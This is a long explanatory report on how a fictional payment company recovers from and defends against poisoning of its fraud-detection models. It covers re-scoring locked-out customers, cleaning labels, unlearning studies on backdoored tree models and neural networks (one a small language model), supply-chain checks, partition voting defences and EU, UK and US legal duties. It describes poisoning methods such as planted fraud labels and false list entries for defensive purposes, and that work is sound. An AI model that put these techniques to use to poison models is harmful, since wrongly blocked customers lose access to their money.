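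Rescoring can repeat wrongful blocks because many models use the number of recently declined payments as a feature. If the poisoned model wrongly declined a customer's payment on Monday, the customer looks riskier on Tuesday, and a clean model given the stored features may also block Tuesday's payment. The team has to recalculate these features as if the wrongful blocks had not happened.

Two clean models also disagree about some payments by chance, so the team can train several and treat customers as affected if any of them would have let their payments through. This includes some people whom the poisoning did not harm, but apologizing to them does less damage than failing to find a customer who was wrongly locked out.

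The search should cover frozen accounts, rejected applications and lowered spending limits as well as payments. The company may also have passed a customer's name to a fraud database that other firms consult. Unless the company withdraws the entry, those firms may keep refusing the customer after the model is repaired.

### Restoring access and paying compensation

The company should first unlock accounts that receive wages or benefits, then other frozen accounts, then blocked cards. It can do this in batches and ask for an identity check at the next login, so nobody has to queue for a call. Staff have to separate the accounts that sanctions or money-laundering law requires them to keep frozen. In some of these cases, they are not allowed to tell the customer why.

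The message to customers should give the date of the block, make clear that they did nothing wrong, and explain how to claim for losses. It should also tell them whether an intruder saw or changed their data. Fraudsters imitate such messages, so the company should ask customers to open its app themselves instead of sending them a link.

A small automatic payment saves customers from proving trivial losses. If the 1,080 wrongful blocks affected 900 customers and each received €25, the total would be €22,500, equal to three days of extra fraud losses under the older model. Customers with larger losses, such as a penalty for late rent, should be able to claim the full amount.

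### Cleaning the labels

Deleting the attacker's 400 rows is not enough to repair the model if the company records blocked payments as fraud, because the model's wrongful blocks have added more false fraud labels.

The team should withdraw every fraud label whose only basis is a block made since the poisoning began. It can find these labels if the database records the reason for each one. A label that rests on a dispute or an analyst's verdict may stay, unless the analyst simply followed the score.

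Blocked payments with uncertain labels should stay out of the training data until better evidence arrives, because marking them all as genuine would teach the new model to allow real fraud. When a customer passes an identity check and confirms a blocked purchase, the company gains a reliable "genuine" label for a borderline payment. The company still needs the sample of payments it let through, because that sample also covers customers who never reply.

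The team also has to rebuild the synthetic frauds and category encodings, as in the tests that leave out one source. It should correct any stored lookups from a tampered list.

If the attacker committed real fraud with stolen cards, the fraud labels are correct and should stay. The company can instead remove the email provider as a feature, so that the model scores these payments on their other characteristics. It can also keep using the identity check instead of blocking that provider's customers. Removing the feature may let some fraud through elsewhere, so the team should measure how much before removing it.

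### Retraining the trees

The surest repair is to train a new model from scratch on the cleaned data. Machine unlearning is a proposed shortcut that adjusts the existing model to behave as if it had never been trained on certain rows. Researchers developed it mainly so companies could honour requests to delete personal data.

Boosted trees are hard to adjust because a change in the first tree affects all the later ones. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) handles this by going through the trees in order. For each split, the method recalculates the gain without the deleted rows and keeps the split if it is still among the best tenth of the candidates. Otherwise it regrows the branch below. It then updates the leaf values.

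In four tests, this method cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to within four percentage points of the rate for a model trained without the poisoned data. But it works only if the company also used it for the original training, because the deletion relies on statistics stored at that time.

The time saved is also small. On a dataset of 5.5 million rows, Lin and colleagues' method deleted 0.1% of the rows in 19 seconds. Training a new model on one processor thread took three and a half minutes with LightGBM and 37 minutes with XGBoost. Training one with a package that runs on a graphics processor took 14 seconds, less time than the deletion.

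In *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets*, Magalhães, Maia and colleagues (2026) divided the training data into five parts, trained a separate XGBoost model on each and combined their predictions. To remove a row, they retrained only the model whose part contained it. A planted backdoor worked almost every time on an ordinary XGBoost model, and full retraining cut this to 6%. With the divided data, the backdoor worked only 7% of the time even before retraining, because four clean models outvoted the poisoned one.

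This result depends on where the poisoned rows are, and the researchers put all of theirs, 0.01% of the data, into one part. An attacker's 400 rows would probably fall into all five parts, so the company would have to retrain every model and would no longer have a majority trained on clean data. Full retraining on the researchers' larger dataset, with 2.2 million training rows, took only about four seconds anyway.

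*FUTURE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for any kind of tree model. It replaces each yes-or-no question with a smooth approximation, shifts the cut-off values until the model's predictions are uncertain for the rows being removed, and copies the new cut-offs back into the original trees. When the researchers removed 10% of the data from two datasets with fewer than 100,000 rows each, the method took 21 seconds less than retraining boosted trees. It does not change the trees' structure or leaf values, so a leaf that exists only because of the poison would remain.

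None of this is worth the trouble for the fictional company, which already retrains its trees every night.

### Unlearning in neural networks

Unlearning is more tempting for large neural networks because they take longer to retrain. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024). They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the original training's computing time. No method removed every kind of poison as well as retraining did.

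In one experiment, a broad attack cut the image classifier's accuracy to 70%, and further training on the clean data raised it to 87%, close to the 89% of a retrained model. But the same treatment usually failed against targeted poisoning, even though overall accuracy looked fine. A fraud team that checked only its company-wide figures would think it had repaired the model while the segment's customers were still locked out.

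Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poisoned examples move a model's weights further than ordinary ones do, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also seem to move the weights in directions that clean examples barely affect, so training on more clean data does not reverse the change. The evidence for both reasons comes from simple linear models, and the researchers did not test boosted trees.

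Later results are mixed:

- *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack.
- *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) tested a method that works without the original training data. It cut a backdoor's success rate in image models from 100% to about 2%, but in one test accuracy fell from 96% to 78%.
- *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) removed about 1,000 detected examples from models that summarise text in 30 to 40 minutes, with little loss of quality.
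- Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, corrected accidental label errors in image classifiers. In a hard case, the best trade-off came within about three percentage points of retraining in one minute instead of 15.

The method that did well in Santana and Cordeiro's hard case gives each bad example a random label and trains the model a little further. They used it with at least ten classes, but a fraud model has only two, so a random label would still be "fraud" half the time. About 200 of the 400 planted rows would keep their false label, which is ten times the number of real frauds in the segment.

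Retraining also fails if some of the poison is still in the data (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). If the team finds 320 of the 400 planted rows, the remaining 80 still make the segment's odds of fraud five times too high. Unlearning has the same problem. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing methods get rapidly worse when the defender has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. When the team can trace the poison to one source, dropping the whole source is safer than picking out rows.

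The company may be unable to retrain an identity-check network from an outside supplier because it lacks the training data. It can instead return to older weights or switch to another model, and use unlearning only as a stopgap.

### Testing and releasing the new model

The team should first test the new model on payments with trusted labels, including several thousand from the affected segment. They should also test similar segments, such as other small email providers, in case the attacker poisoned more than one. The tests should measure the share of fraud the model catches, because a careless clean-up can remove real fraud labels.

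Next, the model runs alongside the live one, scoring the same payments without affecting them. In the email provider's segment, it should flag about six payments a day instead of 42. One day is enough to see this difference, but a week also covers the weekend, when people shop differently.

The silent run does not show how customers and fraudsters react to the new decisions, so the company should then release the model to a small share of traffic. It should randomly select customers rather than individual payments, so that the same person does not get contradictory answers.

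The company would learn almost nothing about the poisoning from a uniform 1% release. The release would include about 20 of the segment's payments a day, and even the poisoned model would block only one of those every two or three days. If the new model receives 25% of the segment's traffic, it should block one or two payments a day, whereas a poisoned model would block ten or eleven. Outside the segment, 1% of traffic is enough to expose software faults.

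The team should decide beforehand which result would end the release. Jagtiani and colleagues propose a similar rule for an AI tool that helps analysts sort fraud alerts. If the tool does not beat the old process within four weeks, it automatically becomes read-only and staff return to manual work.

If the older model is still protecting the whole company during testing, it lets through €7,500 more fraud each day. If it covers only the segment, the extra fraud costs at most €75 a day, so there is no need to rush the tests.

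### Duties to customers

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. This probably covers freezing an account that receives someone's wages, but not declining a single coat purchase. Companies may make such decisions if a contract requires it, the law authorises it or the customer has explicitly agreed. In the contract and consent cases, the customer can demand a human review and contest the decision, but the review is of little use if the reviewer simply repeats the poisoned score.

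Under EU payment law, a provider that blocks a card or online access must tell the customer why, immediately afterwards at the latest, unless security reasons or another law prevent this. It must also lift the block once the reason no longer exists. Once the provider learns that the model was wrong, it therefore has no good excuse for waiting until customers call to lift the block.

The UK has kept the payment rules but relaxed its version of Article 22 in early 2026. Companies there can now use automated decisions more widely, provided they inform customers and offer human review. The Financial Conduct Authority also requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers. Customers unhappy with a firm's answer can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation for distress as well as financial loss.

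No general US federal rule sets a deadline for unfreezing an account. Regulation E requires banks to investigate errors in electronic transfers, but its definition of an error fits a wrong or missing transfer better than a declined one. Federal law also makes banks liable in some cases for failing to carry out a transfer the customer properly ordered. It bans unfair practices too, and the case against Bank of America relied partly on that ban.

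### Reports to authorities

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, payment companies and other financial firms, but not ordinary online shops, to report major IT incidents. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and either involves a malicious break-in that could compromise data or passes at least two thresholds, such as harming more than 10% of the service's clients, lasting more than 24 hours, or costing more than €100,000. The poisoned segment is far too small to reach the client threshold, but the incident could count as major because of its length and cost, or because an intruder got into the labelling system.

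*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines. A bank that becomes aware of the incident at 9:00 on Monday and classifies it as major at 15:00 must send the first notice by 19:00 that day. The notice describes the incident, how staff discovered it and the countries affected. The intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice and covers the effect on clients, the attacker's techniques and the temporary measures. The final report gives the root cause and the losses. It is due a month after the latest intermediate report, so a bank that updates the intermediate report when service returns to normal gets more time.

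GDPR separately requires companies to report breaches of personal data, which include unauthorised changes as well as leaks. An intruder who relabels customers' payments as fraud has changed personal data. The company must then notify the data-protection authority unless the change is unlikely to put people at risk, and must also tell the customers if the risk is high. A false entry in a public list of email domains may not count as a breach, because the attacker never touched the company's records.

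| Duty | Where | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| First notice of a major IT incident | EU | 4 hours after classification and 24 hours after awareness |
| Intermediate report | EU | 72 hours after the first notice |
| Final report | EU | 1 month after the latest intermediate report |
| Notice of a personal-data breach | EU and UK | 72 hours after awareness |
| Bank's notice of a serious disruption to its regulator | US | 36 hours after the bank determines that it has occurred |
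| Answer to a complaint about a payment service | EU and UK | 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional cases |
| Investigation of an error in an electronic transfer | US | 10 business days, or usually 45 days if the bank credits the money meanwhile |

If a bank classifies an incident as major only after the first 24 hours, it has four hours from that point to report it. Weekends do not extend a bank's deadlines for the first two reports.

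Some of the EU rules may change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position on data protection and cyber-incident reporting. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* explains that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next, so companies have to follow the existing rules for now.

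## Controlling which data, models and packages are let in

Once the fictional company has repaired its model, its nightly jobs go back to copying lists and packages from the same public sites. An admission procedure requires each new file to pass a series of checks before the live system can use it. Prevention often works better than detection for data risks, according to supply-chain guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued with agencies from seven other countries. The difficulty of finding 400 planted rows among 10,000,000 supports that view. However, engineers developed most of the standard checks for software, to show where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it. Separate controls are needed to check whether the data itself is correct, such as the entries in a list of throwaway email domains.

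### From download to approval

The company can take every dataset, list, model and package in its inventory through the same steps:

1. Name an owner. One employee answers for the component and decides whether the company still needs it.
2. Record the provenance: the download address, the publisher, the date and, for a dataset, how the publisher collected and labelled it.
3. Fix the exact version and its checksum in the build instructions, so that the installer refuses anything else. This has to include the packages that other packages install.
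4. Verify the signature and the build record, if the publisher supplies them, against the publisher named in step 2.
5. Hold the new version in an internal store for a waiting period. Live servers can read from this store but cannot write to it.
6. Test the version on an isolated machine. For code, this means a malware scan and a comparison of scores before and after the update. For data and models, the team rescores past payments and compares the blocks in each segment.
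7. Have a second person approve the version and enter it in a register. Live systems load only what is in the register.
8. Repeat steps 2 to 7 at every update.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends isolating outside data until it passes tests and keeping a register of approved model versions. It adds that the past data used for comparison also needs protection, because tests against poisoned data are unreliable.

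The fictional company rebuilds its software every night from XGBoost and 140 other packages, too many to review each night. It could rebuild nightly from the approved versions and move to newer ones once a month. Urgent security fixes can skip the waiting period but not the tests. The internal store also needs security fixes, since OpenAI's models reached the internet through a flaw in this kind of program.

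### What a checksum, a signature and a build record prove

A checksum proves that two copies of a file are identical. A company that calculates the checksum at the first download will notice if the file is later replaced. A checksum copied from the same web page as the file is weaker evidence, because an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the checksum too. Neither checksum detects changes made before the file was published.

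A digital signature also identifies the publisher. The publisher signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Secret keys are sometimes lost or stolen, so Sigstore, a free signing service, issues certificates that last only minutes. Each certificate names an account, such as an email address or an automated build job, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log.

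The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has extended this to machine learning. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced a tool that signs models of any format and size. Users who don't want to rely on Sigstore can use their own keys or certificates. In an example from Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the person checking a model has to state whose signature to expect and which login provider verifies that identity. Otherwise, a company could accept any valid signature, including one that an attacker had made in their own name.

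A valid signature shows who published a file and that it is unchanged, but not that the data is sound. A publisher whose training data was poisoned will sign the poisoned model in good faith, and a thief who takes over the publisher's account can sign in the publisher's name. The public log helps a little in the second case, since a publisher who watches it can spot a signature that nobody on the team made.

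A build record shows which source code and build service produced a package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a public specification, grades these records. Level 1 requires only that the record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it, and at level 3, that service also isolates builds so that one cannot interfere with another.

A company that required a valid build record would have rejected the last two malicious Ultralytics releases but accepted the first two, because they came from the project's own automated build.

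### Safe file formats and bills of materials

Many of the model files that can hide code use Python's pickle format. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only numbers and their names, and XGBoost can save its trees as plain text. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends such formats wherever possible because they rarely have significant drawbacks. They remove the usual way of hiding code in a model file, but not every way. In 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed a flaw that let a malicious file run code even in the loading mode meant to accept only weights. Safe formats also don't protect against poisoned weights, which they store unchanged.

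The two main formats for bills of materials are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both now have fields for models and datasets, including the data a model was trained on. A bill of materials does not prove that the list is accurate or that the components are safe, but when a malicious release is reported, the company can search its bills and find within minutes which systems contain it. The build software should generate a new bill with every build, because a list compiled by hand last year will miss packages that other packages have pulled in since then.

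In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that Sigstore signs model files but doesn't cover where the training data came from, while CycloneDX and SPDX describe that history without cryptographic proof. The draft, which is one person's proposal and not a standard, would link the whole chain from training data to individual predictions. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) describes how the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, is working towards tamper-proof records about models. A company can already sign its bills of materials like any other file, which proves who made the statements about the training data but not that they are true.

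### How long to wait

The malicious PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM packages described earlier stayed available for between one hour and about five days. A company that waited a week before installing any new release would have avoided all of them. But a week is not always long enough. In 2024 an engineer found a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression package, about five weeks after the first infected release.

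Waiting works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. This is realistic for packages, because security firms scan new releases and thousands of users install them on the first day. Anyone is much less likely to notice 300 switched labels in a dataset, which could sit in the store undetected for a year, so testing a dataset matters more than waiting.

Pinning package versions has the clearest record of effectiveness, since it protected some LiteLLM users from the 2026 attack. There is little evidence that model signing is even used. HiddenLayer, a security company that co-leads the OpenSSF project, says that NVIDIA is adopting the standard for its model catalogue. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* argues that attackers have already exploited some weaknesses that Sigstore could address. Nobody seems to have measured how many fraud teams verify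 signatures, or whether those that do have fewer incidents.

The table matches the controls to the kinds of tampering in the fictional company's inventory.

| Tampering | Controls that stop or limit it | Controls that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces a dataset or model after the company first saved it | Fixed checksum; signature | Safe file format |
| A thief uploads a malicious package with a stolen password | Fixed version; waiting period; required build record | A signature, if the thief can sign too |
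| An attacker corrupts the publisher's build service | Waiting period; tests on an isolated machine | Signature; build record |
| Someone hides code in a model file | Safe file format; isolated tests | Checksum, if the code was there from the start |
| A publisher releases poisoned weights | Tests by segment | Checksum; signature; safe file format |
| Someone adds a false entry to a public list | Replay on past payments; trial period for new entries | Checksum; signature |
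| Someone edits a list just before the nightly copy and then reverses the edit | Waiting period, with a second look at the source | Checksum of the copied file |
| Someone plants labels in shared fraud cases | Limits on each source; voting among models | Signature of the organisation that shares them |
| An analyst plants labels in the company's own records | Second reviewer; login records; limits on each source | All checks on downloads |
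| A criminal commits real fraud to taint a segment | Identity checks in place of blocks | All checks on origin and on labels |

### Fraud lists that cannot wait a week

Fraud teams have good reason to object to waiting periods. Thieves use a throwaway domain or a hijacked internet address for only a few days, so a list that arrives a week late has lost much of its value. At the fictional company, 50 of the 1,000 daily frauds come from disposable email addresses. If ten of those use domains added to the list within the past week, holding the list back for a week could let through ten more frauds a day, costing €1,500 at an average of €150 each.

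The company can avoid most of this loss by accepting list updates immediately but limiting what a new entry can do. For its first week, an entry triggers an extra identity check, such as 3D Secure, instead of a block. At the pass rates assumed earlier, 10% of fraudsters and 90% of honest customers pass the check, so one fraud a day succeeds instead of ten. If somebody falsely adds the small email provider, about 200 of its customers' 2,000 daily payments fail, compared with all 2,000 under a blocking rule. That is still a lot, so the trial period needs a second safeguard.

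Before each update goes live, software can replay yesterday's payments against the new entries. At the fictional company, nearly 5% of payments from genuinely disposable domains are fraudulent (50 of 1,049). The email provider's domain has a fraud rate of 0.1% and 2,000 payments a day. A person should review an entry before it takes effect if it would affect this many payments with such an ordinary fraud rate. A newly registered domain has no past payments to replay, but wrongly listing it would affect few honest customers.

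A list entry can be given full weight once it also appears on an independent list or is supported by the company's own dispute records. Two lists that copy from each other count as one. The software should also check that the entry is still on the source list, which catches an edit that was reversed after half an hour. Until then, matches to the entry should stay out of the features stored for training, or a false entry will continue to affect the training data after it is removed from the list.

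This method does not suit sanctions lists, because the law doesn't allow a trial week for a sanctioned person. FINOS names watchlists for customer and money-laundering checks, which include sanctions lists, among the outside feeds that an attacker could poison. The company should download sanctions lists directly from the authority that issues them and have staff check doubtful matches quickly.

### Limiting the weight of one source

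The attacker's 400 false frauds could arrive in a file of cases shared by other companies, with a valid signature and no malware. A limit on the file's share of all training data would not stop them, because they make up only 0.004% of the data and under 4% of the fraud labels, so the limit has to apply within each segment.

One possible rule is that an outside source may not carry more weight among a segment's fraud labels than the company's own confirmed cases. The email provider's segment has 20 confirmed cases, so the company uses XGBoost's row weights to count each of the 400 shared rows as 0.05, for a total of 20. In the naive Bayes calculation, the segment's odds of fraud then double, whereas without the limit they rise by a factor of 21. The model starts blocking payments that used to score above 33%, compared with 4.5% without the limit. In boosted trees, the planted rows would make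 up about 5% of the borderline group by weight, too little to get the whole group blocked.

The rule slows learning when the shared cases are genuine. If thieves have opened 400 accounts with the provider, the model will learn from only a twentieth of the evidence. The company can lift the limit for that file after checking a sample of the cases with cardholders or the banks that reported them. It also has to count all accounts held by the same party as one source, since an attacker with five accounts on the sharing platform would otherwise get five allowances.

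### Fifty models that vote

Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. A hash function, a fixed calculation on the row's contents, assigns each row to a part. An attacker who adds or removes one row therefore changes one part, one model and at most one vote.

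Suppose that the company trains 50 models and that, on a particular payment, 40 vote "genuine" and 10 vote "fraud". Each added row can at worst turn one "genuine" vote into a "fraud" vote, which narrows the gap by two. After 15 such rows the vote is 25 to 25. In general:

rows tolerated = (winner's votes − runner-up's votes) ÷ 2, rounded down

Ties need a fixed rule, and Levine and Feizi choose the class with the lower number. If the company numbers "genuine" 0 and "fraud" 1, a tie lets the payment through, so adding or removing any 15 rows can't change the decision. If the 40 votes had been for "fraud", a tie would change the decision to "genuine". The company would then have to subtract one from the gap before halving it, and the decision would be safe against only 14 added or removed rows.

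Each edited row counts twice because editing it can change its hash and move it to another part, which affects two models. The guarantee therefore covers only seven edited rows. For switched labels, the company can avoid this by calculating the hash without the label, as Levine and Feizi do in a version designed for label attacks.

The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which a single planted row can change a model's vote. Most rows would have far less effect, so real attacks usually need more than 16 rows. But the guarantee doesn't protect against the attack on the email provider, because the hash function would spread the 400 rows over the 50 parts, about eight in each, and the segment's odds would rise about 21-fold in every part, as before.

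The company can change that by choosing which models train on each outside source. If all shared fraud cases go to the same five models, a poisoned file can change at most five votes, however many rows it contains. The 40–10 decision becomes 35–15 at worst. The drawbacks are that the other 45 models learn nothing from the shared cases and that the scheme depends on accurate records of each row's source.

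The guarantee also has conditions that are easy to break in a fraud system:

- Training has to be repeatable, so that the same rows always produce the same model. Levine and Feizi sort the rows and fix the random numbers to achieve this.
- The 50 models must not share anything calculated from the training rows. If the company works out one fraud rate per email provider from all 10,000,000 rows, a single planted row affects all 50 models. The same goes for synthetic frauds generated from the full table.
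- The guarantee covers only training rows. A tampered reference list or package can mislead every model at once.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee extends to backdoors if the attacker needs poisoned training data to make the trigger work. The guarantee also protects wrong decisions. If 40 models vote to block an honest customer because of an old labelling error, adding 14 correct rows cannot reverse that decision.

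The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each model sees only a fiftieth of the data. At the fictional company, that is 200,000 rows with 200 frauds. The email provider's segment has only 20 frauds, so at least 30 of the 50 models would see none of them. When Levine and Feizi tested their label-attack version on handwritten digits, the predictions for at least half of the test images withstood more than 600 switched labels. Accuracy stayed above 93%, compared with more than 99% for ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection with 50,000 small training photographs, the general version protected the predictions for half of the test set against only nine added or removed training images. None of these tests used fraud data, where losing one percentage point of accuracy could mean 10,000 more wrongly handled payments a day.

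Later refinements have not removed the trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains stronger guarantees by using each row to train several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, these voting schemes are within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends combining models trained on different data, but concedes that this may be impractical where the risk is low. For most payment companies, confining outside sources to a few models looks like better value than the full guarantee.

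Once the models exist, requiring a larger majority to block a payment takes even fewer resources. If 35 of the 50 models must vote "fraud", the attacker in the example has to change 25 votes instead of 16. The company then no longer blocks fraud that gets 26 to 34 votes, so payments in that range should get an identity check.

### What officials recommend

The security agencies' advice on sourcing is detailed but not binding. In May 2025, American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies published joint advice on AI data security. They recommended tracking provenance, checking that data has not changed in storage or transit, and signing each authorised revision of a dataset. The Australian-led guidance, published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, recommends bills of materials for both software and AI, and security requirements in suppliers' contracts. It also states that attackers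 are already poisoning training data, but describes no cases.

The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives auditors common codes for attacks. A lockout can fall under availability poisoning (NISTAML.013) or targeted poisoning (NISTAML.024), so a risk register should list both codes.

### Rules for models and suppliers

American regulators replaced their 15-year-old guidance on model risk in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, covers data, parameter values and complete models from third parties. It advises banks to understand how a bought-in model works and what data its makers used, to keep checking its results, and to consider what happens when several models rely on the same data.

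The guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices. Its definition of a model excludes simple fixed rules, such as one that blocks every domain on a downloaded list, although tampering with that list is the fastest way to lock customers out. The guidance also excludes generative AI, such as a language model that suggests fraud labels to analysts. An American bank that applies its controls only to what the guidance calls a model would leave both the list and the language model unprotected.

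Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied model-risk principles to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Under these principles, the banks should also consider applying controls like those for models to complex decision rules that have a material effect on the business.

Supplier rules work badly for open-source components because a free download usually comes without a contract. The EU's DORA, in force since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, which would not include a list of email domains maintained by a volunteer. The detailed rules under DORA also require firms to keep track of the open-source libraries behind their critical services and, where feasible, to test open-source code before using it. These rules clearly cover XGBoost, but they were written with code in mind,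 so a firm could follow them carefully and never examine a public dataset.

Singapore's new rules are broader but do not apply yet. The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms will be accountable for AI that others develop or operate for them. The requirements on oversight and risk management start on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life cycle follow a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Until then, firms can rely on the authority's 2021 technology-risk guidelines, under which they should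 review and test open-source code before adding it to their software.

### The EU AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but the act makes an exception for those that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, limit the exception to systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. It still applies to these systems when a lender later uses their output in a credit decision. The draft's typical example is a tool that spots forged identity documents, so the exception would cover some of the image models discussed earlier.

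The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the exception narrowly, as not covering systems that look for money laundering, although most of these are not high-risk because they don't assess creditworthiness. Insurers get no such exception for systems that price health or life policies. If fraud detection is only one feature of such a system, the whole system is high-risk.

The fictional company's model only stops suspicious payments, so it is very likely outside the high-risk category. A bank that used one model to detect fraud and set overdraft limits would have to show that fraud detection was the model's main purpose. The Commission's interpretation could still change. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

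The high-risk duties for credit scoring were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still working on the others, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

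For auditors, the most important consequence of the exception is that a model used only to detect fraud will not have to meet Article 15 of the act, even though it can cut a customer off from a bank account within a fraction of a second. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered pretrained components. Credit-scoring models will have to meet this requirement from December 2027.
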